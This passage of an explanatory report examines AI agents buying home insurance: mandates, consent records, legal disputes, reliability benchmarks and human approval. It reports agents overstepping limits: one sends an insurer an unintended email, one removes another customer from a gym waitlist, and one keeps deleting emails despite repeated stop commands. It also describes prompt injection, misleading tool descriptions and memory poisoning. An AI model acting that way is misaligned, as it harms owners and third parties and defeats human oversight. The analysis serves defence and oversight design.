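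Blackburn and colleagues illustrate this with an AI agent that may pay approved cloud vendors up to $5,000 at a time and $25,000 a month. When two $4,000 requests arrive with $5,000 left for the month, the ledger accepts only one. A $50,000 payment to a new vendor goes to the finance director and a second approver. Their approval covers only that payment and doesn't raise the agent's limits. This rule is sensible for insurance too, because a homeowner who approves a $2,600 policy once hasn't agreed to pay $2,600 every year.

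The protocol would need some adapting for insurance. Its suggested minimum digest includes the payer, payee and amount, but not the deductible or cover. An assistant could swap a $1,000 deductible for a $5,000 one at the same price without changing any of those details. The digest also has a field for the purpose or invoice, so an insurer could put a hash of the whole quote there.

The paper reports no tests of the protocol's speed or resistance to attack. Atomic reservation is a standard database technique, so there is little reason to doubt that it would work. It is far less certain that banks, insurers and software companies would all accept one another's authority records. Blackburn and colleagues state that the protocol doesn't stop a criminal who has taken over a legitimate AI agent and can still use its key, or one who deceives an authorised person about what a payment is for.

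### Anumati and the insurer's terms

A mandate sets out what the homeowner allows. The insurer may also set conditions, such as requiring an AI agent to show the customer a disclosure before binding a policy. *Anumati* (Kadaboina, 2026) proposes a way to record how an AI agent deals with such conditions. Kadaboina once built a system that recorded exactly which terms of service people had accepted, and found that the median user spent less than four seconds on the screen.

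In his scheme, the insurer publishes its terms as separate, numbered clauses. The assistant must record whether it understood each clause and whether it disputes it. Before each tool call, it also records which clause it considered, what it decided and why. If it disputes a clause that governs `bind_policy`, the insurer must block that tool but can still let the assistant request quotes. The assistant must make a new record for each new version of the terms. It must also make one when its underlying AI model changes, because another model might interpret the same clause differently.

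Kadaboina reports more testing than the ChainIT paper does. He wrote a formal specification of the consent process and used a program to check every state the process could reach within set limits, including a maximum of three versions of the terms. The program found no violations of nine required properties, including that no tool call happens without consent. He also ran 35 unit tests on the code and a demonstration with two AI agents, in which the caller's software blocked a request to profile customers and allowed a statistical analysis.

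The tests didn't cover dishonest callers, and the code doesn't yet verify signatures. An assistant can therefore record that it understood a clause and then break it. The combined records prove at most that the assistant wrote down a reason before it acted, so Kadaboina's term for them, "proof of adherence", is too strong. The records also don't show that the homeowner authorised the assistant to accept the insurer's terms, so the insurer would still need her mandate.

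### Whether existing law leaves a gap

Blycha and colleagues argue that better protocols alone can't solve this problem. Protocols can show that an AI agent exists and had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly gave it authority. They call this the "legal attribution gap". To close it, the law would have to specify six things about every act: for whom the AI agent acts, with what authority, whether that person has legal capacity, what rights and obligations follow, how to enforce them, and who is liable for any loss.

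The proposed Autonomy Under Law Architecture would register each AI agent and tie it to an identified person or company. Legal instruments that software can evaluate would set the agent's authority, and a system would check each act against them as it happened. The researchers want registries to be independent of AI companies, arguing that a company shouldn't own the infrastructure that governs its own products. Simulations comparing the design with current methods were still running when they wrote, so they had no results. They acknowledge that the benefit depends on how many participants register.

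FBT Gibbons takes nearly the opposite view of the law, and expects courts to decide cases about AI agents under the existing rules on agency and assent, without a special body of AI contract law. Those rules already deal with principals who weren't present and agents who exceeded their authority. But the firm also thinks that many companies' systems don't yet produce the evidence needed to apply the rules, such as a record that separates what the user instructed from what the system inferred.

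The homeowner's purchase mostly supports FBT Gibbons's view. She is an identifiable adult with an account, and existing law can determine her rights and duties under a policy. Proving what she allowed is harder, but a signed mandate would do that without a national registry. Blycha and colleagues are right that courts answer slowly, which matters to an insurer that must accept or refuse a request within seconds. Their case is also stronger when AI agents delegate to one another. If the homeowner's assistant hands the task to a shopping agent, which hands it to a broker's agent, the insurer may have no practical way to trace the request back to her. A mandate should therefore state whether the assistant may pass on its authority, and the safest default is that it may not.

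Better credentials can also create new disputes. If the homeowner sets a limit of $2,400 and a software fault puts $4,200 in the credential, the insurer could argue that she had represented the higher figure as her limit. Blycha and colleagues leave open whether a credential that misstates its scope can create apparent authority. The homeowner would reply that the software made the statement, but she would struggle with that argument if she had chosen the software and told the insurer to rely on its credentials.

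### When the customer agrees and the site objects

A customer who authorizes an AI assistant to act for her may not be able to give it permission to use someone else's website. The main American case on this, *Amazon v. Perplexity*, concerns shopping. Perplexity's Comet browser includes an AI assistant that can buy things on Amazon for its users. In October 2025, Amazon demanded that Perplexity stop disguising Comet as Google's Chrome browser and respect Amazon's decisions about AI agents in its store (Amazon, 2025).

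Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. In March 2026 a district judge temporarily barred the assistant from the password-protected parts of Amazon's site. She found strong evidence that Perplexity entered customers' accounts with their permission "but without authorization by Amazon", according to Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser*.

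The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, lifted the ban on 4 August. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) explains that the judges considered the assistant "a tool, not a person", so the user was the one who accessed Amazon's computers. They worried that Amazon's theory could make ordinary users criminally liable for using AI agents. The court found "little to no existing caselaw" on who is responsible for such agents. It ruled only on access under these laws and did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways. It added that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service with users.

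Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, but on 10 September the court left the ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then turned to contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) describes an amended complaint against Perplexity, reported on 21 September, and a block on Meta's Muse. Muse users saw a notice that an unauthorised AI agent was violating conditions customers had accepted. Amazon objected that Muse didn't identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had already stated that Muse can't see people's passwords. The case against Perplexity continues in the district court.

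So the customer's permission may be enough to keep her assistant's maker from breaking the hacking laws, at least on facts like these, but it doesn't override the site's terms. In comments on McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman points out that the ruling could expose users themselves to claims. He also expects courts to look closely at how much the software's maker does to help. Courts might therefore treat an assistant that runs on its maker's servers differently from one that runs on the customer's own computer.

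An insurer could block personal agents from its website, just as Amazon blocked Muse. The harder case is an assistant that gets through and buys a policy from an insurer whose terms forbid AI agents. Anyone who makes an offer can limit who may accept it and how, so after a fire the insurer might argue that no contract ever formed. This argument would be weak if the insurer knew it was dealing with an AI agent and took the premium anyway, but more plausible if the assistant had posed as an ordinary browser. A personal agent should therefore identify itself, even though some sites will turn it away, because a homeowner who is refused before a fire still has time to buy a policy elsewhere.

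## How often agents make mistakes or are misled

The homeowner's assistant can still misread a policy even if a mandate stops it from spending more than $2,400. A good demonstration shows that an AI agent can do a task (capability), but not that it does the task correctly every time (reliability).

Two similar-looking scores measure them. *pass@k* is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and *pass^k* is the chance that all of them do. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) treats the first as an upper bound on performance and the second as a lower bound. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, then

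$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k \qquad\qquad \text{pass}^k = p^k$$

An agent that succeeds half the time has a 94% chance of succeeding at least once in four attempts, but only a 6% chance of succeeding in all four. The first measure suits work such as writing computer code, where someone can throw away the bad drafts. It is a poor guide to binding insurance, because a failed attempt can leave the customer with a policy she has to pay for.

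*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) also measures whether an agent takes similar steps each time. An assistant that chooses the right policy every year but takes different steps to do so is harder to audit.

### Small error rates add up

Guidewire's sequence for a home quote has 12 steps. If each step works 99% of the time, all 12 work in 89% of quotes ($0.99^{12}$). An assistant that handles a renewal correctly in 90% of runs has a 43% chance ($0.9^8$) of getting eight annual renewals in a row right. An insurer that processes 20,000 renewals with a fault rate of 0.5% issues 100 wrong policies.

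The first two results assume that failures are independent. The last column below shows which results are possible with the same error rates if nobody knows how the failures are related.

| Case | If failures are independent | Without that assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 12 steps at 99% each | 89% | 88% to 99% |
| 8 renewals at 90% each | 43% | 20% to 90% |
| 20,000 renewals with 0.5% faults | About 100 wrong, usually between 80 and 120 | 100 on average, but possibly none in most years and thousands in one |

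An AI agent's errors in insurance are often not independent. If an agent enters the wrong roof age at the second step, the price at the last step will be wrong too. If it misreads something unusual about one house, it will probably make the same mistake every year, while the neighbour's renewals all go through correctly.

A fault in shared software is worse for the insurer because it can affect many policies at once. The Illinois Department of Insurance examined Lemonade's home, car and pet business and published the results in July 2025. According to a summary by the vendor Dimension Labs, a bug in scoring drivers affected all 116 car renewals in one group of files, and a bug in roof ages affected all 116 home insurance files in another. These faults were in the insurer's systems, not in AI agents, and Lemonade fixed them to the regulator's satisfaction. But thousands of personal agents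 running on the same language model could similarly share a fault.

### Tests in banking and customer service

The closest well-documented test to insurance work is *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026), which simulates a bank with 698 documents on its products and procedures and sets 97 tasks, such as replacing a card or closing an account. The average task requires information from about 19 documents and between nine and ten tool calls. A second language model plays the customer, who may change the facts partway through. In one example, the agent freezes three lost debit cards and the customer then finds one of them. The agent passes a task only if the bank's database ends up exactly as it should.

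In March 2026 the best model, GPT-5.2, passed 25.5% of tasks on a single attempt. No model passed more than 13.4% of tasks on all four attempts. If every task had been equally hard and the attempts independent, a model with GPT-5.2's score would have passed only 0.4% on all four. The agents therefore tended to pass or fail the same tasks each time.

Scores have since doubled. On Artificial Analysis' running leaderboard, *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, Qwen3.8 Max is first at 51.3%, followed by Grok 4.6 at 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 at 50.5%. The comparison with earlier scores is rough because the test has changed between versions. *Learning on the Job* (2026), which used the test in July to study Claude Sonnet 5, specifies version 1.0.1, then the current version.

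Agents can now pass almost all of an older test from the same family, in which they help customers fix phone problems. LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom* lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 99.3%, though even that rate would mean 140 failures in 20,000 renewals. The older tests mostly gave the agent its tools and procedures at the start, while in the banking test it has to find them. Even when Shi and colleagues gave the agents the right documents, the best score was only 39.7%, because the agents also had to apply complicated rules to a particular customer's account. Working with an insurer's underwriting rules and policy wording is probably more like the banking test than the phone test.

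These tests repeat the same task, whereas an insurer's system handles the same kind of request for thousands of different customers. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (April 2026) comes closer to that by testing agents on 33 kinds of office task in ServiceNow, a widely used system for managing company requests, with ten versions of each that used different records and values. An agent that worked by calling tools, as an MCP client does, succeeded at least once on 33% to 55% of the kinds of task, depending on the model behind it. With all four models, it failed at least one of the ten versions of every kind of task. A successful test purchase of insurance for one house is therefore weak evidence that purchases for other houses will succeed.

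*DMAIC-Bench* (October 2026) tested newer models on analytical work with several stages. It divides its tasks into tiers labelled "go", "divert" and "stop", and counts a task as a success only if every decision is right. GPT-6 Astra got each "stop" task right either on all three attempts or on none. Claude Sonnet 5 was also more consistent on the "stop" tasks than on the "go" tasks. Eleven of the 13 agents got no "divert" task right on all three attempts, and the best, GPT-5.6 Luna, got 11% of them right on all three.

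If the homeowner's insurer drops water backup from its renewal offer, her assistant faces something like a "divert" task, in which it should stop renewing and look for a replacement. If failures of this kind recur from one attempt to the next, running the assistant again or having a second copy of the same model check its work won't fix much.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends repeated runs, with minimum acceptable results set before testing starts. It reports task success, rule compliance, attempts at forbidden actions and recovery from errors separately rather than as one average. Separate scores are sensible for insurance because an agent that fills in addresses perfectly could have a good average even if it occasionally cancels the wrong policy.

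### Choosing between policies

An assistant can be consistent and still choose badly. If it always picks the first quote on the list, repeated runs with the same list will give the same answer. To find the fault, a tester has to change something that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the quotes, which is why the financial-services profile measures "robustness to controlled perturbations" as well as consistency.

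Suppose three policies meet the homeowner's limits. A tester could show them to her assistant in all six possible orders, then rewrite the sellers' descriptions without changing the cover or the price. The assistant should choose the same policy each time. If it chooses whichever quote comes first, a seller who controls the order can decide which policy she buys.

An agent that guesses instead of asking can make a poor choice as well as a mistake in an application. In the banking test, Shi and colleagues found that some models settled on an early guess when a customer's request was vague.

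Sellers can exploit such weaknesses on purpose. In *SoK*, a review of security in commerce between AI agents, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn that language models may be swayed by persuasion, adversarial framing and anchoring, in which an opening figure affects how later ones are judged. For example, an insurer's sales agent might open at $2,616 and then come down to $2,350, even though its $2,100 policy met all the homeowner's conditions. It might also call a policy "Complete" when the policy excludes water backup. The review cites work by Allouah and colleagues and by Kapoor and colleagues as direct evidence that sellers can exploit models' biases in negotiation. It doesn't estimate how often this would work on someone buying home insurance.

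Much of this risk is avoidable. The model can extract the deductible, limits and exclusions from each quote, and ordinary code can then discard the policies that fail the homeowner's conditions and sort the rest by price. This keeps the seller's adjectives out of the step that makes the choice. Some important factors, such as how well an insurer treats people after a flood, are hard to record as structured data, so the model would still have to make some judgments.

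### Instructions from someone else

Prompt injection is text placed where an AI agent will read it to make the agent follow someone else's instructions. It works because a language model receives its user's request and the contents of a web page or email as one stream of text, and can't reliably tell which parts are instructions to follow. For example, a contractor's report in the homeowner's email could contain a line addressed to her assistant.

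Even without hidden text, agents can also follow instructions from the wrong person. Singapore's information technology regulator, IMDA, warns that OpenClaw, a popular open-source personal agent, may accept instructions from anyone in a chat channel it has joined. If a restaurant's staff shared a channel with the agent, a waiter could use it to change the restaurant's insurance.

The Model Context Protocol maintainers borrow the "lethal trifecta" test from the software developer Simon Willison. An attacker can steal data if an agent can read private information, encounters untrusted text and can send messages out. The homeowner's assistant does all three when it searches her email, visits sellers' websites and submits applications. Each tool may come from a different server and look harmless alone, so the maintainers assess the risk of the whole session. An attacker can cause an unwanted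 purchase if the agent only reads untrusted text and has a `bind_policy` tool.

Tool descriptions can also be used to mislead an agent, because the model reads them to decide which tool to use. A dishonest server operator can describe a tool as the best source of home insurance quotes, and that claim alone may be enough to make the agent choose it. Mao and colleagues therefore want software to verify where a tool came from and whether its description is accurate before the agent uses it. Checking the result afterwards is too late to stop the agent from sending its owner's data to the wrong place.

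An April 2026 review identifies 12 ways a weakness in one part of a system causes harm in another, and describes four of them as the most immediate dangers.

| Path | How it causes harm | A case in insurance |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt to transaction | Planted text triggers an action nobody asked for | A web page gets the assistant to bind a policy |
| Tool to reasoning | False data leads to a bad decision | A comparison tool reports a $5,000 deductible as $1,000 |
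| Tool to transaction | A tool alters a correct request | The assistant accepts $2,100 and the tool submits $2,616 |
| Supply chain | A compromised add-on changes transactions unnoticed | A "policy finder" add-on swaps the insurer |

The false deductible and the altered request need different remedies. Comparing the tool's data with another source can expose the false deductible, but it doesn't help with the altered request, because the assistant's decision was right. Detecting the alteration requires checking that the insurer received what the assistant approved, for example by using a digest of the whole quote.

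TechRadar's *Here are the OpenClaw security risks you should know about* reports that Cisco's security researchers audited 31,000 add-ons for AI agents and found at least one vulnerability in 26% of them. A vulnerability is usually a careless mistake, so this figure doesn't measure how many add-ons were malicious.

No protocol that Mao and colleagues assessed protects against all the types of threat they describe. MCP helps control access to tools and record their use, but it can't detect whether someone has misled the model. The review concentrates on cryptocurrency and payments between programs and largely omits traditional payment systems, so it is more useful as a list of what could go wrong in insurance than as an estimate of how often it will.

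Mao and colleagues rate checking each proposed action against fixed rules as the most robust single defence of those they compare. They worry about the delay in fast markets, but a homeowner renewing in December can wait thirty seconds. Their objection to having several models check one another is more serious for her, because models trained on similar data may all be misled by the same text. But if planted text steers her assistant to a $2,380 policy from an insurer that is slow to pay claims, the purchase may still pass a fixed-rule check because it meets every condition in her mandate.

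An attack can also affect decisions long after the conversation ends, because many assistants keep notes for later and an attacker may get a false fact into them. Home insurance is unusually exposed to this because a year passes between purchases, and by the next one the homeowner is unlikely to remember where her assistant got the age of her roof.

### Incidents with real owners

The incident closest to insurance involves OpenClaw and the insurer Lemonade. The original source is a short, undated post by a user named Hormold on OpenClaw's *Shoutouts* page, which contains mostly admiring comments from users. Hormold wrote that his agent "accidentally started a fight" with Lemonade "because of a wrong interpretation of my response". He said that after the agent's email, Lemonade began to reinvestigate his case instead of rejecting it at once.

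The story changed as other people repeated it. In TechRadar's version, the agent drafted and sent a legal rebuttal without being asked. James Li's article for actuaries, *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, cites a company blog for its account, in which an agent escalated a dispute and the insurer reopened an investigation. Hormold's own words suggest that he told the agent something and it misunderstood him. That is a different fault from acting without any instruction, and asking him to confirm the draft email would have been a more obvious remedy for it. The post doesn't include the email or Lemonade's side, so nobody can tell from it whether the email caused the insurer to look again. The case also concerns a claim, not a purchase. It is good evidence only that a personal agent can send an insurer something its owner didn't intend.

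Hormold was pleased with the outcome, but an agent that argues with an insurer can just as easily hurt its owner. If the homeowner's assistant had written to her insurer about the storm damage and repeated that the roof was ten years old, it would have made a second false statement.

Agents sometimes harm people other than their users. In *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system*, Bonk (August 2026) reported that the agent had removed another customer from a waiting list. An agent could similarly change a stranger's insurance policy if the insurer's server lets callers change any policy whose number they know.

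A case outside insurance bears on whether an owner can recover from an agent's mistake. Summer Yue, a director at Meta Superintelligence Labs, watched OpenClaw delete emails from her inbox. A screenshot that Willison published shows her telling it to stop at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03 p.m. while it kept issuing commands. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer, which took minutes. An owner may not have that long to stop an insurance purchase, because a request to bind a policy can take effect in seconds.

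*My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, by pashpashpash, describes an agent that ran its own online account and cryptocurrency wallet. After a technical error stopped the agent, its owner started a new session, and the agent lost all the information from the old one. An insurance assistant could lose its memory in the same way between binding a new policy and cancelling the old one. The software around the model should therefore store the information the assistant needs separately, including the list of policies it has already bought.

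All these accounts come from owners who chose to publish them or from reporters who found a striking story. They show that certain failures happen, but counting them wouldn't give a failure rate, because people rarely write about renewals that go as planned.

### What the tests can't show about live policies

The benchmarks above all use simulated customers, and none binds a real policy. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared real people with 31 language models playing customers on 165 airline and shopping tasks, and found that the models behaved differently from the people. An agent that does well with an orderly simulated customer may do worse with a homeowner who answers two questions out of five and then leaves.

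The scoring is also too simple for insurance. Every task in the banking test has a correct final database, which two reviewers checked, but there is no such correct answer for how much cover a particular house should have. The scoring would also treat a misspelt street name and a missing water-backup endorsement as equal failures. But a live insurer's server may reject a bad request before it does any harm, so an agent's error rate isn't the same as the rate of wrong policies.

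The tests are too small to estimate the most important error rates precisely. If an insurer checks $n$ independent policies and finds no errors, it can be 95% confident only that the true error rate is below roughly $3/n$. Even if an agent completed all 97 banking tasks correctly, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3%. To show that fewer than 0.5% of renewals are wrong, an insurer would have to check about 600 and find no errors.

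Waiting for customers to complain would miss most of these errors in the first year. If one home in twenty has a claim each year, only about five of the 100 homeowners with wrong policies will make a claim in that time, and some of their errors won't affect it.

Insurers should already have much of the data needed to measure how often agents make mistakes or are misled. Their systems can record which requests they refused, which policies staff corrected within a month, which customers cancelled soon after buying, and which claims failed because of a wrong answer on the application. Insurers rarely publish any of this data. The Illinois examination shows that a regulator can obtain the underlying files and report an error rate for each kind of violation, though it covered an insurer's compliance, not AI agents.

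The most useful comparison would be between mistakes in policies that AI agents bought and mistakes in similar policies that customers or producers arranged. The policies need to be similar because personal AI agents may handle the simpler houses, while people handle older ones with several previous claims. Without that comparison, even a reliable error rate of 0.5% would be hard to judge, because homeowners who fill in the forms themselves also get details such as the age of the roof wrong, and may do so more often.

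## What human approval must be to count

Approval, in the strict sense, is a person's decision to allow one specific act before it takes effect. Insurers and software vendors often promise to keep a "human in the loop", but the phrase also covers arrangements in which a person becomes involved only after the customer owes the premium.

### Before, during and after a purchase

| Kind of oversight | In the homeowner's case | Can it stop a bind? |
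|---|---|---|
| Consent in advance | She signs a mandate with a $2,400 limit | Yes, if software enforces the mandate and the mandate covers the fault |
| Approval of one act | She sees one quote and allows or refuses it | Yes, if the system waits for her answer |
| Supervision while acts run | She watches her assistant work and can halt it | Rarely, because a bind can take effect in seconds |
| Review afterwards | She or the insurer checks the policy the next day | No, it can only repair the result |

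Supervision is more useful when a task has several steps. If the homeowner sees that the new policy is wrong, she may still have time to stop her assistant from cancelling the old one. A review the next day can get the new policy corrected or cancelled, but if a pipe bursts overnight, the insurer will settle the claim on the policy as it stood.

Some products ask users to approve a plan instead of each step. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) gives the example of Devin, a coding agent. The homeowner's plan might be to get three quotes, buy the cheapest policy that meets her conditions and then end the old one. Approving this plan is a detailed form of advance consent, because nobody yet knows the terms of the policy she will get.

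### "Bind policy for $2,310?"

An approval counts only if the person sees the terms that matter, can refuse, has time to decide, and approves exactly what the system then executes. Suppose the homeowner's phone shows "Bind policy for $2,310?" with Yes and No buttons. The price is within her limit, so she presses Yes. The invented figures below show what such a prompt could leave out.

| Term | Her current policy | The policy behind the prompt |
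|---|---|---|
| Yearly premium | $2,250 | $2,310 |
| Limit on the house | $500,000 | $450,000 |
| Deductible | $1,000 | $1,000, but $9,000 for wind damage |
| Water backup | Up to $10,000 | Up to $5,000 |
| Age of the roof | 25 years | 10 years, guessed from a listing |

She would probably have refused if she had seen this table. The wind deductible is the hardest of these terms to catch automatically, because a check that reads only the main deductible would find $1,000 and pass the policy.

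The Model Context Protocol recommends that clients show users a tool's inputs before calling the server. For the `bind_policy` request described earlier, those inputs are a quote number, a premium, a start date and a technical key. A host could follow the recommendation and still not show the customer the deductible. The host needs to fetch the terms behind the quote number and show how they differ from her current policy.

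The No button lets the homeowner refuse a quote, but it's unclear what her refusal covers. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle permissions, raises the question of what "deny" means when an agent can find another way to do the same thing. If the homeowner says no because she distrusts the insurer, her agent might find the same insurer's policy through a broker and ask again. A better prompt would let her reject the quote, reject the insurer or stop the search.

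She also needs time to decide, and silence should never count as approval. If the prompt arrives the night before her old policy ends, refusing could leave the house uninsured, so she has little choice. An assistant that asks two weeks earlier gives her time to read the terms and look elsewhere.

Finally, her approval should be tied to the full quote, for example through a digest. If the insurer reprices the policy at $2,330, the assistant has to ask her again, unless the screen showed that she was approving any price up to, say, $2,350.

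An employee who approves purchases for a company also needs the knowledge to judge them and the authority to refuse. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a test called tracing, which requires a system's behaviour to be traceable to a person who understood it and could influence it. A clerk who must approve 400 insurance policies an hour does not meet this requirement, even if the log names the clerk beside each one.

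### How people answer permission prompts

The best data on approval habits come from coding, where AI agents often ask for permission. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those commands are probably harmless, so the figure doesn't prove that users are careless. To test this, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

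The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user. Anthropic also cites the result as a reason to replace prompts with its own automated check. But the fall during a session fits other evidence. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that among 241 people reviewing code written by GitHub Copilot, the approval rate rose by 9.1 percentage points over time. Copilot might have improved, but an analysis of the reviewers' comments suggests that habit is the more likely explanation.

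People do look harder at some requests. Anthropic users refuse 3% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans they see. Some of those rejections will be changes of mind, but users can also judge what is in a plan, which they often can't do with a line of code. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about AI agents and users' files, and found 31 in which the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do. In 80 of the reports, the user had let the agent act without asking.

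In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) compared three ways of giving an AI assistant permission. In the experiment, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised the assistant through a simulated day. It attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task, such as adding $12 travel insurance to a trip.

| How people gave permission | Unrequested actions blocked | Approved the travel insurance when asked |
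|---|---|---|
| They decided on every action | 59.6% | 12 of 34 |
| A model allowed some actions and passed on the rest | 53.9% | 22 of 44 |
| They set standing rules first | 39.6% | 19 of 31 |

The standing rules let people choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. After statistical adjustment, people with rules had a blocking rate 20 percentage points lower than people who decided on every action (95% confidence interval, 8 to 32). They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, but approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Setting rules may have made them feel protected, though the experiment can't establish this. Participants in all three groups reported a lot of control.

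Participants in Yan's study didn't spend their own money, and some may have liked the idea of travel insurance even though they hadn't asked for it. Still, the result is a reason for the homeowner's mandate to forbid optional extras if she doesn't want them. If the mandate instead tells her assistant to ask first, she may be busy when she has to decide.

### Evidence from lending

People who review an AI system's recommendations may also show automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. Participants corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort. An approval screen would create the same problem if approving took one tap but correcting the roof's age meant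 filling in a five-page form.

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. All four had experts doing tasks like those in their own jobs, while many of the nine paid online workers to judge matters in which they had no stake. An experienced underwriter may therefore do better than the coding testers. The homeowner has a large stake in her policy but little expertise.

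Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, tested 1,411 banking and human-resources professionals in Italy and Germany. The participants chose between pairs of applicants for loans or jobs, and two-thirds of them had advice from an AI system. Even when the system graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They ignored much useful advice, yet they were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair, so their review didn't filter out the bias. Participants without AI advice somewhat favoured women, while those advised by the discriminatory system favoured men.

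*Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (ASU News, 2026) describes a field experiment in which review by loan officers improved decisions. The gains came from a few cases in which the officers corrected the algorithm's mistakes, and too much disagreement made results worse. Officers who could see the factors behind a recommendation didn't disagree much more often, but they were better at choosing which recommendations to correct. This is another reason to show an insurance reviewer the source of each answer.

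Tiredness and pay also affect human review. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, analysed a small-business lender's loans and found that loan officers added less profit beyond the AI's recommendations when they were mentally fatigued. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, people acting as loan officers avoided explanations of the AI's predictions when their bonuses depended on repayment. Insurance reviewers might also avoid explanations if they are paid by the number of policies they clear.

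Comparable figures for insurance are hard to find. *AI in Life & Health underwriting and claims*, by the reinsurer Swiss Re, warns of automation bias and recommends "productive friction", such as assigning someone to argue against the AI's answer, but it offers no measurements.

### Which purchases to send to a person

In this illustrative comparison, AI agents bind 1,000 policies, 20 of which are faulty. A careful reviewer catches 90% of the faulty policies they review, and one who approves out of habit catches 30%. The insurer can also rank the policies by risk, and the riskiest 100 include 16 of the 20 faulty ones.

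| Method | Reviews | Faults caught | Faults left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful review of everything | 1,000 | 18 | 2 |
| Habitual clicking through everything | 1,000 | 6 | 14 |
| Careful review of the riskiest 100 | 100 | 14.4 | 5.6 |

Careful review of everything is best in theory, but the coding data suggest that reviewers won't stay careful for long, so an insurer that asks for it may get the result in the second row. Reviewing only the riskiest 100 takes a tenth of the work and leaves between five and six faults.

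This depends on how well the ranking identifies faults. If the 100 ranked riskiest held only six of the faults, reviewing them carefully would catch 5.4 on average, slightly fewer than clicking through all 1,000 out of habit. A random 100 would hold about two.

To decide where to stop, an insurer can compare the cost of a review with the loss it is likely to prevent. Let $p$ be the chance that a purchase is faulty, $d$ the share of faults a reviewer catches, $H$ the average loss from a fault and $c$ the cost of one review. A review is worth its cost when

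$$p > \frac{c}{d \times H}$$

Suppose a review costs $15 and one home in twenty has a claim each year. In Massachusetts, the wrong roof age could cost the homeowner a $40,000 claim, or $2,000 a year on average. The insurer should then refer any purchase with more than a 0.8% chance of that fault for review. A $5,000 deductible instead of $1,000 costs her $4,000 per claim, or $200 a year on average, so the threshold for that fault is about 8%. The riskiest 100 purchases have a fault rate of 16%, which is above both thresholds, while the other 900 have a rate of 0.4%, which is below both.

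These thresholds are probably too high for the most serious faults, because losing $40,000 once can hurt a household much more than losing $200 two hundred times. An insurer that counts only its own costs will also refer too few purchases, because it pays for the review while the customer bears most of the loss.

Nobody knows a purchase's exact chance of being wrong, so the insurer has to start with features it can observe. It could refer every purchase in which the agent inferred an answer that affects the price, the new policy has less cover than the old one, or the premium looks implausible. After a few months it can count the faults. If 40 purchases relied on an inferred roof age and six were wrong, the rate is 15% and the insurer should keep the rule. If 200 purchases switched insurers and one was faulty, that feature probably doesn't justify a referral by itself, although one fault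 is too few to be sure.

The insurer also needs to know whether its reviewers are closer to 90% or 30%. It can copy Anthropic's method by putting a few faulty test cases in the queue and blocking the system from binding them. *Habituation at the Gate* recommends rotating reviewers and rechecking long runs of approvals. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* adds that reviewers should form their own judgment before they see the AI's recommendation, and give a reason whether or not they agree with it.

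### What European law requires

If the homeowner lived in Dublin, three EU laws would provide for human involvement in automated decisions, but none would require her to approve what her own assistant buys.

Article 14 of the AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. In insurance, that category covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies, so her home policy falls outside it. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, disregard or override its output, and stop it. The provider must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) questions whether awareness is enough, since the bias also comes from a system's design and the setting where people use it. Anthropic's experiment supports that doubt. Its testers knew that someone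 was evaluating them, though not on what, and most still approved the dangerous command.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions include decisions necessary to enter into a contract, but even then the company must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. An insurer whose software refuses the Dublin homeowner would probably have to offer her these safeguards.

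A company can't necessarily avoid article 22 by having an employee give final approval. In the *SCHUFA* case (C-634/21), a lender refused a woman a loan after a German credit agency gave it her score. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, if an insurer's clerks reject every house that scores below 600, producing the score is arguably an automated decision too. *Better together* cites *SCHUFA* as one of two rulings in which the court linked fairness with human intervention.

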